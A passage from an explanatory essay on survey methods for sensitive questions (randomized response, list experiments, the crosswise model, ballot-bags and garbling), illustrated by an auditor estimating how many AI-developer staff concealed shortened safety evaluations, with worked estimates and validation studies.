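Someone who rolls a 1 has to say that she saw a shortened evaluation and kept quiet, even if she never saw one. Some people refuse to say this, and others who have something to hide say "no" whatever they roll. Peeters and colleagues distinguish two fears behind such *self-protective* answers. People with the trait worry that a "yes" will expose them, while people without it worry that a "yes" will make them look guilty.

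Even modest disobedience distorts the estimate a lot. About 67 of the 400 staff roll a 1. If a fifth of them say "no" instead of the required "yes", there are about 13 fewer "yes" answers, the share of "yes" answers falls from 23.3% to 20%, and the estimate falls from 10% to 5%.

The estimate is five percentage points too low whatever the true share is. If the true share were 3%, the estimate would be −2%, and the auditor would know that something had gone wrong. But an estimate of 5% would look plausible even though the true share was 10%. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that maximum likelihood, a standard estimation method, turns negative results into zero, so an auditor who uses it should also look at the uncorrected figure.

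In *Validity of Forced Responses in a Randomized Response Model* (1982), Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan tested whether respondents follow the device's instructions. They fixed its outcomes in advance, so they knew which respondents it had directed to say "yes". On a question about homosexual experiences, about 25% of those respondents said "no". In the survey of 400 staff, disobedience at that rate would cut the estimate from 10% to below 4%. An auditor could not ethically repeat this test at a company, because it requires secretly removing the protection respondents think they have.

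People can also cheat by saying "yes" whatever they roll, as an employee who wants her company to slow down might. Moran and Naor point out in *Polling with Physical Envelopes* that the analysis gives these people more weight than honest respondents. If 20 of the 360 staff with nothing to report did this, they would add about 6.3 percentage points to the estimate, compared with five if they lied in answer to a direct question. Other respondents may fail to follow the procedure, which is one explanation for the voter turnout estimates of more than 100% in Holbrook and Krosnick's *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (2010).

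### Estimating how many people cheat

An auditor can estimate the amount of cheating by giving two randomly assigned groups different chances of being directed to say "yes". *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions* (Clark and Desharnais, 1998) develops this method for the one-sided design, in which the device directs respondents either to say "yes" or to tell the truth. The method assumes that a share π have the trait and admit it, a share β honestly say "no" unless directed to say "yes", and a share γ cheat by always saying "no". If the chance of a forced "yes" is *q*, the share of "yes" answers is π + β*q*. Raising *q* therefore produces more "yes" answers only from the β share. The two groups' values of *q* give two equations, which the auditor can solve for π and β, and the remaining share is γ.

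Clark and Desharnais simulated 1,000 respondents, of whom 3.7% were honest about having the trait and 9.9% were cheaters. Half had a 75% chance of a forced "yes" and gave 346 "yes" answers. The other half had a 25% chance and gave 127. From these counts, the method estimated 3.5% for the trait and 8.9% for cheating. A survey of the same population that used a single fair coin would have estimated the trait at about −6% on average.

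The method cannot show how many of the cheaters have the trait. If none of them do, the estimate for the whole group is 3.5%, and if all of them do, it is 12.4%. Clark and Desharnais considered data with this much cheating unusable. Their method also assumes that nobody always says "yes", and that people are equally likely to cheat under both sets of odds. Böckenholt and colleagues call the second assumption strong. It could easily fail, because a "yes" is less incriminating when most people have to say it, and some respondents will notice.

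Böckenholt and colleagues instead looked for cheating in the pattern of answers to several questions. The Dutch surveys had four questions about hiding an improvement in one's health from the benefits agency. Each had a one-in-six chance of a forced "yes", so someone who followed the instructions and had nothing to admit would say "no" to all four only 48% of the time. People who always say "no" therefore produce more all-"no" questionnaires than one would expect from the other answers.

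In one version of the model, about 13% of respondents said "no" to everything. In another, about 17% refused to give a forced "yes" but were otherwise honest. Both versions fitted the data about equally well and gave estimates of rule-breaking almost twice as high as the uncorrected ones. If the people who always said "no" were mostly rule-breakers, even the corrected estimates are too low.

These models also need an assumption about how the true answers relate to one another, for example that anyone who has broken the most serious rule has broken the milder ones too. They need several questions because, as van der Heijden and colleagues point out, researchers cannot distinguish cheating from a low true share with only one. An auditor at an AI developer might ask about a shortened evaluation, a skipped review and an unreported near-miss in the same survey, though each additional question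 would reveal a little more about the respondent.

Another approach is to make the instructions less unpleasant to follow. In the 2000 Dutch survey, respondents had two stacks of cards, one with 80% red cards and the other with 20%. They named the colour of a card from the first stack if their true answer was "yes" and from the second if it was "no", so nobody had to say "yes". Estimates of rule-breaking were substantially higher than in the 2002 survey, which used dice. Böckenholt and colleagues suspect that the cards offered more privacy. This is consistent with the two designs, since "red" multiplied the odds that the true answer was "yes" by four, while "yes" in the intended dice design multiplied them by 5.5. But the surveys were two years apart and had different respondents, so the cards may not explain the difference.

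Moran and Naor designed two procedures, using sealed envelopes or scratch-off cards, that make it harder for respondents to disobey the randomization. In one, a respondent can cheat only by stopping early and has a fixed chance of getting caught, which lets the pollster estimate how many people cheat. In the other, respondents cannot bias the result by ignoring the randomization. A dishonest pollster could uncover someone's true answer, but the respondent would find out. Both procedures enforce only the randomization, so an engineer who wants to hide what she saw can still enter "no" as her true answer.

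## How does a list experiment work?

A list experiment hides each person's answer by asking only how many statements on a list are true for them, so it needs no dice, cards or envelopes. A randomly chosen half of respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the technique in her 1984 dissertation. Blair and colleagues call it political scientists' preferred format for sensitive questions.

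### A list for AI staff

An auditor who wants to know how many staff kept quiet about a shortened safety evaluation might ask them how many of these statements are true:

- I have used an AI model for something outside work this month.
- I concentrate best in the morning.
- I concentrate best in the evening.
- I keep my appointments in a paper diary.
- In the past year, I saw a safety evaluation cut short and did not report it.

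Half the staff would see only the first four items. Suppose the engineer uses AI at home and works best in the morning. She would answer "two" if she got the short list and "three" if she got the long one. If her team lead saw the "three", he could not tell whether it included the item about the evaluation or the one about a paper diary.

That protection disappears if he knows she has no diary. The harmless statements therefore should not cover anything the company records, such as travel or office attendance. They should also be close enough to the survey's subject that the sensitive statement doesn't stand out. Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone (2022), in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*, shuffled the statements for each respondent, partly because a sensitive statement that always comes last could attract attention.

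### From counts to an estimate

The usual estimate is the *difference in means*:

π̂ = (average count on the long list) − (average count on the short list)

Suppose 400 staff take part, 200 with each list, and 10% of each group kept quiet about a shortened evaluation. If people count 1.9 harmless statements on average, the short-list group reports 380 true statements in total. The long-list group reports 400, because 20 people have one more to count. The averages are 1.9 and 2.0, a difference of 0.1, so the estimate is 10%.

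Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, set out what has to hold for this estimate to be right on average:

1. *Random assignment.* Chance alone decides who sees which list.
2. *No design effect.* Adding the sensitive statement does not change how many harmless statements a person counts.
3. *No liars.* Everyone for whom the sensitive statement is true includes it in their count.

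People do not have to answer honestly about the harmless statements, as long as they would answer them the same way on either list. For example, someone embarrassed about keeping a paper diary could leave it out of her count.

The auditor can guarantee random assignment, but the other two assumptions depend on the respondents. Even perfect privacy would not make everyone count the sensitive statement. An employee who is sure that nobody can identify her might still leave it out to keep the auditor from learning that a tenth of her colleagues kept quiet, perhaps because the finding would hurt the company.

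### Counts that give the answer away

The long list does not protect everyone. Corstange (2009) points out in *Sensitive Questions, Truthful Answers?* that a count of zero shows that the sensitive statement is false for that person, and a count of all the statements shows that it is true. On the list above, even a count of four would show that it is true, because nobody concentrates best in both the morning and the evening.

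*Ceiling effects* and *floor effects* both lower the estimate. A ceiling effect occurs when people for whom every statement is true leave out the sensitive one to avoid exposing themselves. A floor effect occurs when people for whom only the sensitive statement is true report zero because they fear that readers will guess which statement they counted.

The size of the error depends on how common the harmless statements are. If four unrelated statements are each true of 90% of staff, all four are true of about 66%. If everyone in that group hid the sensitive statement, an estimate that should be 10% would fall to 3.4%. If each harmless statement is true of half the staff, only 6% have all four true and another 6% have none. Even if everyone in both groups hid the sensitive statement, the estimate would be 8.8%.

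Corstange recommends including a statement that most people would say yes to, a pair of statements that are rarely true of the same person, or both. Researchers often also add a statement that few people would say yes to. In the example, the AI statement is the common one, the morning and evening statements are the pair, and the paper diary statement is the rare one.

### Checking for design effects

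A sensitive statement can change how people answer the rest of the list. Blair and colleagues describe several ways this could happen in their supplementary materials. For example, people may judge statements relative to one another, which seems more likely with opinions than with facts about diaries. People may also report a count closer to zero to make clear that the sensitive statement is not true of them.

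This last reaction could ruin a survey of AI staff. Suppose ten of the 200 people with the long list have nothing to hide and should each report a count of two, but report zero to be safe. The group's total drops by 20, which lowers its average by 0.1, so an estimate that would have been 10% falls to zero.

Blair and Imai devised a test that can detect some of these problems. If the assumptions hold, the extra statement either raises a person's count by one or leaves it unchanged. Zero therefore cannot be a more common answer on the long list than on the short one, except by chance. More generally, for each number *y*,

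share with *y* harmless statements true and the sensitive one true = P(count ≤ *y* on the short list) − P(count ≤ *y* on the long list)

A similar formula gives the share of respondents for whom *y* harmless statements are true and the sensitive one is false. A share can't be negative, so the test checks whether any estimated share is too far below zero to be due to chance.

They tried the test on a 1991 American survey that asked people how many things on a list made them angry or upset. The short list covered petrol taxes, athletes' salaries and pollution. One version of the long list added a black family moving in next door. About 1.3% of people given the short list reported zero, compared with 3.0% of those given the long one, which implied that −1.7% of people were upset only by the black family. The p-value was 0.022, just below the threshold of 0.025, so there was evidence of a design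 effect. When the long list added a statement about affirmative action instead, the p-value was 0.394.

In the example of the ten nervous employees, about 11 people would report zero on the long list and one on the short list, and the test should detect that. But if the ten reported one instead of two, the estimate would fall to 5% and the test would probably miss it. Blair and Imai warn that passing the test does not rule out a design effect. The test can also miss effects that raise some people's counts and lower others'.

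### Why 400 people are too few

Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate when the two groups are the same size:

Var(π̂) = [π(1 − π) + 4*V* + 4*C*] / (*n* − 1)

Here π is the true share and *n* is the total number of respondents. *V* is the variance of the harmless counts, and *C* is their covariance with the sensitive answer (roughly, whether people with higher harmless counts are more likely to have the sensitive trait). *V* usually affects the standard error most. If each of four unrelated harmless statements is true of half the staff, *V* is 1 and, assuming *C* is zero, the standard error for 400 people is about 10 percentage points.

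With a true share of 10%, the auditor would typically report a range of −10% to 30%, so she could not rule out that nobody had kept quiet. About one in six such surveys would produce a negative estimate. The die method in the previous section had a standard error of 3.2 points with the same 400 people. A list experiment like this one would need roughly 4,000 people to match it.

The list experiment is imprecise because only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and their answers to it are combined with their answers to up to four others. In the 1991 survey, the standard error for the black-family statement was 5.0 percentage points. Blair and Imai calculate that a direct question giving the same estimate would have had a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

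### Three ways to get a more precise answer

**Choosing statements that offset each other.** Suppose 95% of staff have used AI outside work, 50% concentrate best in the morning, 35% in the evening, and 10% keep a paper diary. The morning and evening statements are negatively correlated, and together they add exactly one to most people's counts. About three-quarters of staff then have a harmless count of two. *V* falls from 1 to about 0.27, and the standard error falls from 10 points to 5.4.

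That is a reduction in variance of more than 70%, compared with the 40–55% that Blair and colleagues report for careful choice of harmless statements. But it also gives respondents less privacy. When most people's harmless count is two, a three looks suspicious. With these numbers, a three on the long list means a 51% chance that the person kept quiet about an evaluation, whereas a "yes" in the die survey meant a 36% chance. About 8% of those who kept quiet would have a true count of four, which proves that they did. If everyone had the same harmless count, every truthful answer to the long list would reveal whether the person had kept quiet.

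**Using two lists.** In a *double list experiment*, every respondent answers two lists with different harmless statements. Half see the sensitive statement on list A, and the other half see it on list B. The auditor calculates the difference in means for each list and averages the two. Because everyone now sees the sensitive statement once, the variance falls by about half. The standard error drops from 10 points to about 7, or from 5.4 to just under 4 if both lists are as carefully built as the one above.

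The estimate's variance falls further if people with high counts on one list also tend to have high counts on the other, because the estimate depends on the difference between each person's two counts. Aksoy and colleagues designed their lists this way to ask Americans about transgender people at work, and estimated that 73% would be comfortable with a transgender manager. Direct questions about such attitudes understated negative views by six to seven percentage points.

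Two lists also create more opportunities for error. The auditor has to find eight suitable harmless statements instead of four. An engineer who sees the sensitive statement on the first list may answer the second more cautiously, even though it contains only harmless statements.

**Adding a direct question.** Some people will admit to a sensitive trait when asked outright, so the list is only needed to find those who will not. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, put both questions to everyone and combined the answers:

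π̂ = *D* + (1 − *D*) × (difference in means among those who said "no" directly)

*D* is the share who say "yes" to the direct question. If 20 of the 40 people who kept quiet say "yes", *D* is 5%. Of the remaining 380 people, 20 (5.3%) are still hiding it, so the formula gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053, or 10%.

The combined estimate improves precision most when many people say "yes" to the direct question. In Aronow and colleagues' experiments with about 1,000 online workers, it reduced the variance by more than half on topics where around half said "yes", but by only 14–20% where about a tenth did. In the example, where 5% say "yes" and *V* is 1, I expect the variance to fall by about 6%, which leaves the standard error near 10 points.

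The direct question also brings back the risk that the list removes, because the survey data now include an explicit "yes" from everyone who admits to the sensitive item. Aronow and colleagues advise against using their method where an admission could endanger the respondent. The method also assumes that nobody falsely answers "yes" to the direct question.

Asking both questions allows a useful check. Among people who say "yes" directly, the average count should be one higher on the long list than on the short list. When Aronow and colleagues asked the direct questions first, the gap for a statement about the news channel CNN was only 0.70. Few people have reason to hide an interest in CNN, so careless counting seems a likelier explanation than lying. The check would be of little use to the auditor, though, because with about ten open admissions in each group, the gap would have a standard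 error of around 0.45.

### When a longer list raises the count

The long list has one more statement than the short one, and the extra length alone can raise people's counts. Someone who is not reading closely may pick a number near the middle, which is higher for a list of five statements than for a list of four. The estimate then includes people who merely reacted to the length of the list.

Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, measured this *mechanical inflation* in a face-to-face survey in Singapore. One group saw four harmless statements. Another saw the same four plus a *placebo statement*, which is a statement that is false for practically everyone. This one said that the prime minister had invited them to dinner at his official residence the following week. The average count should have been the same in both groups, but it was 1.72 in the first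 and 1.85 in the second. By the usual calculation for a list experiment, that difference would mean that 13% of people had such an invitation.

The inflation was concentrated among people with little schooling. The average for those with no more than primary education rose from 1.49 to 2.08 between the two lists, while the average for college-educated people was 1.74 on both. In the published version (Riambau and Ostwald, 2020), inflation also appeared only among less educated respondents. Most technical staff at an AI developer have degrees, so the problem may be smaller there, but people with degrees also rush through long questionnaires.

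Ostwald and Riambau's remedy is to add a placebo statement to the short list, so that both lists have the same length. They suggest something unlikely but possible, such as having spent last New Year's Eve at the top of the Eiffel Tower. An impossible statement, such as being able to teleport, might stop people from taking the other statements seriously.

*Dealing with measurement error in list experiments* (2021) shows theoretically that placebo statements, which make the two lists equal in length, do not in general eliminate the bias from inattentive respondents. Suppose a tenth of the 400 staff pick any possible number at random. Without a placebo, they average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, which raises the estimate from 10% to 14%. With a placebo, they average 2.5 on both lists and contribute nothing to the difference, so the estimate is 9%. That is much closer to 10% but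 too low, and it would fall further if more people answered at random.

An auditor can screen out some of these people with a question that tells them which answer to select. Aronow and colleagues asked one, and only two of their 1,023 recruits failed it. The CNN result suggests that some of those who passed still miscounted.

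## Do these methods recover the truth?

Randomized response and list experiments give correct estimates on average if respondents do what the designs require. Most studies that test whether respondents do so compare the estimates with answers to a direct question, and the indirect methods usually look good by that standard. They look much worse in the few studies where researchers knew what each respondent had done.

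### Three ways to test a method

Suppose an auditor directly asks half the staff at an AI developer whether they saw a safety evaluation cut short and did not report it, and uses the crosswise model to ask the other half. The direct question gives an estimate of 4% and the crosswise model gives 12%. Most researchers would apply the "more is better" assumption and conclude that 12% is closer to the truth, because people deny embarrassing things more often than they falsely admit to them.

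The extra eight points could also come from false positives, meaning people who saw nothing but misread the instructions or clicked without thinking. Höglinger and Jann point out in *More is not always better* (2018) that more honesty and more confusion can both raise an estimate, so a higher number alone is weak evidence that a method works.

A stronger test compares the estimate with a group total known from elsewhere, such as official turnout in an election. This test can still miss errors that cancel out. For example, if 10 of 100 people have a trait, but five of them hide it and five people without it are counted as having it, the estimate is right even though half the people it counts don't have the trait.

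The strongest test of an indirect method requires knowing every respondent's true answer. Indirect methods hide individual answers even from researchers, so researchers can't check them one at a time. They instead separate the people who have the trait from those who don't and use the method to estimate how common the trait is in each group. A perfect method would give 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021) call this *partition validation* in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*.

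### The favourable evidence

The best-known evidence for randomized response is a 2005 meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues. As Höglinger and Jann summarise it, the analysis mostly covered face-to-face and paper surveys published between 1965 and 2000. It concluded that randomized response gave more valid results than direct questions on average, though results varied a lot. It found only six published studies that checked individual answers. In newer online surveys, however, randomized response estimates have, with few exceptions, either matched those from direct questions or differed from them in the wrong direction.

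List experiments have a similar record. Kuhn and Vivyan cite a count in which list experiments significantly outperformed a direct question in 63% of 48 comparisons, judged by "more is better". Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) instead compared survey estimates of how people had voted in an anti-abortion referendum with the official result, and the indirect methods came closer than the direct question. That is better evidence, but comparing totals cannot rule out individual errors that happened to cancel.

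The main favourable review of the crosswise model is *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, by Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021). They found 45 studies, of which 39 relied on the "more is better" assumption and only one checked individual answers. The crosswise model tended to give higher estimates than direct questions, especially for more sensitive behaviour, and they called it "a valuable and promising tool".

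Their result on sensitivity is weaker than it sounds, because careless answers would produce the same pattern as honest ones. They treated a behaviour as more sensitive the further its direct estimate was from 50%. But random answers pull estimates towards 50%, which changes very low estimates a lot and estimates near 50% hardly at all.

### Checking against what people did

Höglinger and Jann ran an experiment in which they knew how many people had cheated. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had each play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In the first game, players silently predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. No individual cheat could be identified, but only one player in six should have won, so the surplus of claimed wins showed how many had cheated. In the second game, players had to roll a six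 to win, and the computer recorded the roll.

Afterwards, the researchers asked players whether they had reported their result honestly. They asked some players directly and used the crosswise, forced-response or unrelated-question design for the others.

About 25% of players cheated in the prediction game, but only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. The forced-response and unrelated-question designs did not do significantly better. The crosswise model identified almost 30% of the cheaters, but it also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Its overall estimate was about 15%, and roughly eight of those 15 percentage points came from honest players. No other method's estimate was closer to the true rate, so a researcher who compared only the overall figures would have judged the crosswise model the most accurate.

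In the second game, about 5% of players cheated, and the direct question gave roughly the right figure, perhaps because players realised that the researchers could check. The crosswise estimate was about eight points too high, and the method counted 11.9% of honest players as cheats. The forced-response estimate was slightly below zero, which suggests that some people refused to say "yes" when instructed to.

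Höglinger and Jann excluded everyone who failed an attention check, so the false positives came from people who had passed it. These participants, who were doing online tasks for a dollar, may still have been less careful than engineers would be when answering questions about their own workplace.

Kuhn and Vivyan tested list experiments on voting, which matters more to people than a $2 game. They asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had voted in the 2017 general elections, then checked their answers against official records. When asked directly, 29% of non-voters in New Zealand and 27% in London claimed to have voted, while hardly any voters said they had not.

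The list experiments classified seven to eight percentage points fewer people correctly than the direct question did, although they seemed to help by the usual standards. In New Zealand, the direct question underestimated non-voting in the population by 15.8 percentage points, and the list experiment by only 10.2. Both list experiments also passed the standard diagnostic checks, including Blair and Imai's test for design effects. But the records showed no sign that non-voters had become more honest. Instead, the share of voters wrongly counted as non-voters was higher than with the direct question, by 7.3 points in New Zealand and 6.4 points in London.

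The evidence that non-voters did not become more honest is weak, because the samples contained few of them. The New Zealand result is compatible with anything from 25 points fewer false denials to 46 points more. The increase in false positives is clearer in New Zealand, but the increase in London could be due to chance.

*Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using tax records. The researchers surveyed 3,383 businesses in Kampala, Uganda, and linked their answers to the files of two tax authorities. They compared a direct question, a list experiment, randomized response and a payment scheme meant to reward honest answers. The four methods gave very different estimates of how many businesses broke the tax rules, but were about equally accurate when the researchers checked them against each firm's record.

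The methods' estimates differed by about ten times their standard errors. Two auditors who used different methods at the same AI developer could therefore publish narrow ranges that did not overlap, and neither would have a statistical reason to doubt their own. Markhof and colleagues recommend using several methods and combining the results in a model whose final range reflects the disagreement between them.

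### Asking about things that almost nobody has done

True answers for individuals are hard to get, and an auditor at an AI developer will not have them. In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) proposed an easier test that asks about something true of practically nobody, as a placebo statement does in a list experiment. Any estimate well above zero must then consist of false positives.

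Researchers asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Of the roughly 550 people asked directly, none reported a transplant and two reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8% and 5%. Its estimate for excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the one from direct questioning, which researchers would normally have taken as a sign that the method was working.

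Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021) with 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, and added a question about dengue fever. Crosswise estimates for the three conditions ranged from 5.2% to 14.7%.

List experiments did better. Five of their six estimates were not significantly different from zero, and the exception was an estimate of 9.6% for organ transplants in Switzerland. This result is more favourable than Kuhn and Vivyan's, and the disagreement is unresolved. List estimates are so imprecise that a survey of this size could easily miss a bias of a few points.

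Researchers can also ask about something rare that people like to claim. More honesty should then lower the estimate, while random answers should raise it. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, asked residents of Konstanz, a German town, about donating blood. The direct question gave an estimate of 11% and the crosswise model gave 22%, while Red Cross records suggested that the true figure was below 4%. None of their five experiments on different topics showed that the crosswise model had made answers more honest.

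### Why rare behaviour is the hardest case

Let π be the true share and *R* the share of people who answer a crosswise question at random. Walzenbach and Hinz give a formula for how random answers change the responses, from which it follows that, on average,

estimate = (1 − *R*)π + *R*/2

People who follow the instructions contribute the true share, and people who answer at random contribute 50%. If 2% of staff kept quiet about a shortened evaluation and 10% answer at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. The same amount of carelessness does far less damage when the behaviour is common:

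| True share | Estimate if 10% answer at random | Estimate divided by true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | – |
| 2% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 32% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

When a behaviour is rare, false positives can easily outnumber true ones because nearly all respondents have not done it and could be miscounted. In the 2% case, random answers account for five of the estimate's 6.8 percentage points. A company where nobody had kept quiet would get an estimate of 5%. With 400 respondents and a birthday question like Höglinger and Diekmann's, the standard error is about three points, so the auditor could not distinguish between the two companies.

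If the only problem is that people hide the truth, a direct question can underestimate a true share of 2% by at most two points, which happens when everyone in that 2% denies it. The crosswise estimate is 4.8 points too high. At the same true share, the crosswise model's bias exceeds two points once slightly more than 4% of people answer at random.

The same formula applies to list experiments in which careless respondents pick any possible number. An auditor might reasonably expect serious events, such as unreported harmful ones, to be rare, so this problem would be worst for the most important questions.

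### How much lying is there to correct?

Blair and colleagues compared direct and list estimates in 264 experiments to find out how much direct questions usually bias results. For behaviour and attitudes that researchers expected people to underreport, direct estimates were four percentage points lower than list estimates on average. The gap was eight points for vote buying. In surveys where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for authoritarian regimes, direct estimates were 14 points higher. For racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice, the average gap was close to zero.

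The bias varies widely around these averages. For topics where Blair and colleagues expected underreporting, the bias in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 26 points of underreporting to 19 points of overreporting. They also calculated bias by treating the list estimate as the truth, so if list experiments produce false positives, they overestimated how much people underreport.

They also calculated when a list experiment has a smaller typical error than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the direct question has to be off by more than 5.5 percentage points, and with 2,000 by more than four. These figures assume that respondents answer the list correctly, so they favor the list experiment. Since underreporting cannot exceed the true share, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is unlikely to be more accurate than a direct question if fewer than about 5% of staff have something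 to report.

Kuhn and Vivyan worked out a similar threshold for classifying respondents correctly. If 9% of people have the trait and 7% answer the list carelessly (the cautious estimate of carelessness for their own surveys), a list experiment beats a direct question only if more than 39% of people with the trait would lie when asked directly. If 14% answer carelessly, the threshold is 78%. Lists do better when the trait is more common. If 30% of people had it, Kuhn and Vivyan would expect a list to beat a direct question at about the level of lying they observed.

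AI staff might well lie more about a hidden shortcut than New Zealanders do about voting. If three-quarters of those with a shortcut to report would deny it, and such shortcuts were fairly common, an indirect method could be the better choice despite its false positives.

### When respondents avoid the sensitive answer

False positives raise an estimate, but some respondents give false negatives, which lower it. The World Bank's *Sex, Lies, and Measurement* describes two tests that Chuang, Dupas and colleagues used to check for errors without knowing the true answers.

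The first test uses a double list experiment, whose two lists should give estimates that differ only by chance. When researchers tried this in Côte d'Ivoire with 12 sensitive statements, the two estimates differed significantly for five statements among women and four among men.

Their second test used randomized response with even odds of being told to lie. Half the answers should then be "yes" whatever people have done, so the test can't estimate the behaviour, but it can check whether people follow the instructions. In Cameroon, the researchers asked four questions about sexual behaviour, and the highest share of "yes" answers was 36%. Most of the shortfall came from people who had denied the behaviour when asked directly. Some of them probably hadn't done it and disliked having to say they had.

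List experiments can provoke a similar reaction, even though they do not require anyone to say "yes". Kotsadam and Løvgren, in *Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments* (2025), used two lists to measure domestic violence among more than 24,000 people in Norway. On both lists, adding the statement about violence significantly lowered the average count, so the usual calculation would give a negative number of victims. Kotsadam and Løvgren suggest that some respondents were "fleeing", meaning that they reported a lower count to avoid any association with violence. Floor effects alone did not explain the result. A shortened safety evaluation carries a different stigma, so the effect may be smaller at an AI developer.

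### Can better surveys fix the problem?

Defenders of the crosswise model can argue that these failures come from poor surveys rather than from the method itself, and some of the evidence supports them. Wolter and Diekmann found that 58% of their Swiss respondents spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, and that they produced more false positives than the others. Some of the harmless questions were also flawed. In one version, the researchers assumed that 84.5% of people's mothers had a house number starting with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% of the Swiss respondents they asked directly said their mother did.

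When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured shares instead, the students' false positive rates were no longer significantly different from zero. The Swiss panel's rates fell but stayed above zero. The students' result is the most encouraging one for a survey of AI staff, who probably resemble university students more than people paid to fill in questionnaires. To do the same, an auditor would have to ask a separate group of staff the harmless questions, which leaves fewer people to answer the sensitive one.

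Checking whether people understand the method has helped less. Wolter and Diekmann's respondents rated their own understanding above 4.5 out of 5 on average. When asked whether they had clicked at random, fewer than 5% of the Swiss respondents said yes for any of the three conditions, and correcting for them barely changed the estimates. Walzenbach and Hinz found no improvement among people who had answered crosswise questions in earlier years. For list experiments, Kuhn and Vivyan identified the 12% of their London sample who had rushed the question and could not recall the first or last statement on the list. Among everyone else, the list experiment was about as accurate as the direct question.

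Another proposal is the *extended crosswise model*, which divides respondents into two groups with opposite harmless questions. One group might get "Was your mother born in January or February?" and the other "Was your mother born between March and December?" If everyone follows the instructions, the shares answering "same" in the two groups add up to 100%, apart from chance variation. If some people always tick "same", the total is above 100%, and the auditor knows something is wrong.

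The extended model detects one kind of careless answer, but not random answers like those in the 6.8% example. People who tick at random add equally to "same" and "different" in both groups, so the total stays at 100% while both estimates move towards 50%.

The auditor can also correct for random answers by using Höglinger and Diekmann's question about a condition that nobody has. If that question gives an estimate of 5%, the formula above implies that 10% of people answered at random, and the auditor can correct the 6.8% back to 2%. But both estimates contain sampling error. With 400 staff, the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the auditor would report a range from below zero to about 11%. The correction also assumes that people are equally careless on both questions, which may not hold if the sensitive one makes them nervous.

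### A bag of folded papers

Walzenbach and Hinz suspect that the strange format of crosswise questions may make people worry about their privacy. John and colleagues made the same argument in 2018 about older randomized response designs. If they are right, surveys may do better to ask an ordinary question and protect the answer in a way that people can see.

Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a "ballot-bag" method in Egypt. Interviewers asked 8,385 people whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Each person wrote the answer privately on a sheet without a name, folded it, put it into a transparent bag and mixed it with the sheets already there. The same people also answered a direct question and took part in a double list experiment.

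The ballot-bag and the list experiment gave similar estimates, both higher than the direct question's, but only the ballot-bag was about as precise as the direct question. This difference in precision mattered when the researchers tested whether a jobs and training programme had changed people's plans. The ballot-bag showed a clear fall among men (p < 0.01), while the list experiment showed no significant effect (p = 0.66).

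Crépon and colleagues had no record of people's real plans to check answers against, so their evidence is that two methods, the ballot-bag and the list experiment, agreed. However, when they estimated how well individual answers matched, the methods were consistent for men but not for women.

Still, the ballot-bag avoids two problems that have affected the other methods. Respondents have less to misunderstand because they do not have to follow a die roll or count statements, and the method adds no deliberate noise to the data. However, it offers anonymity but not deniability. If all three people who worked on an evaluation put a "yes" into the same bag, anyone who opens it knows what each of them said. An auditor would need to mix answers from many teams and find something equally convincing for remote staff, who cannot see the bag.

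## What changes when the employer could retaliate?

Most respondents in the validation studies answered strangers who had no power over them. But the engineer would be answering a question about her own team lead, who may still be reviewing her performance when the next survey is held. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) uses game theory and laboratory experiments to study surveys in which people fear retaliation. Its theory predicts that, in these surveys, randomized response will work no better than a direct question, but *hard garbling* will work better. In hard garbling, the survey system itself changes a known share of "no" answers to "yes" and leaves every "yes" as it is.

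### How the die stops protecting people

Suppose the 400 staff from the earlier example use the die again, and 40 of them kept quiet about a shortened evaluation. If they all follow the rules, someone who answers "yes" has a 36% chance of being one of the 40.

Suppose staff think managers might see the answers. Someone with nothing to report who rolls a 1 is supposed to say "yes", but she could lose a promotion for it and gains nothing by it. Nobody else can see the die, so she can say "no" instead. If half of the people in her position do that, there is a 53% chance that someone who says "yes" has something to report. The chance rises to 85% if nine in ten do it, and to 100% if all of them do.

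By then, a "yes" exposes the engineer as much as it would in reply to a direct question. She will therefore say "yes" only if she would also have said it when asked directly, which is why Chassang and Zehnder call the two designs strategically equivalent. If everyone says "no", the usual formula gives an estimate of −25%.

List experiments have the same weakness, because the respondent again controls what she sends. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a manager may tell his staff to give the smallest plausible number if a high count could incriminate him.

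### Why garbling should hold up better

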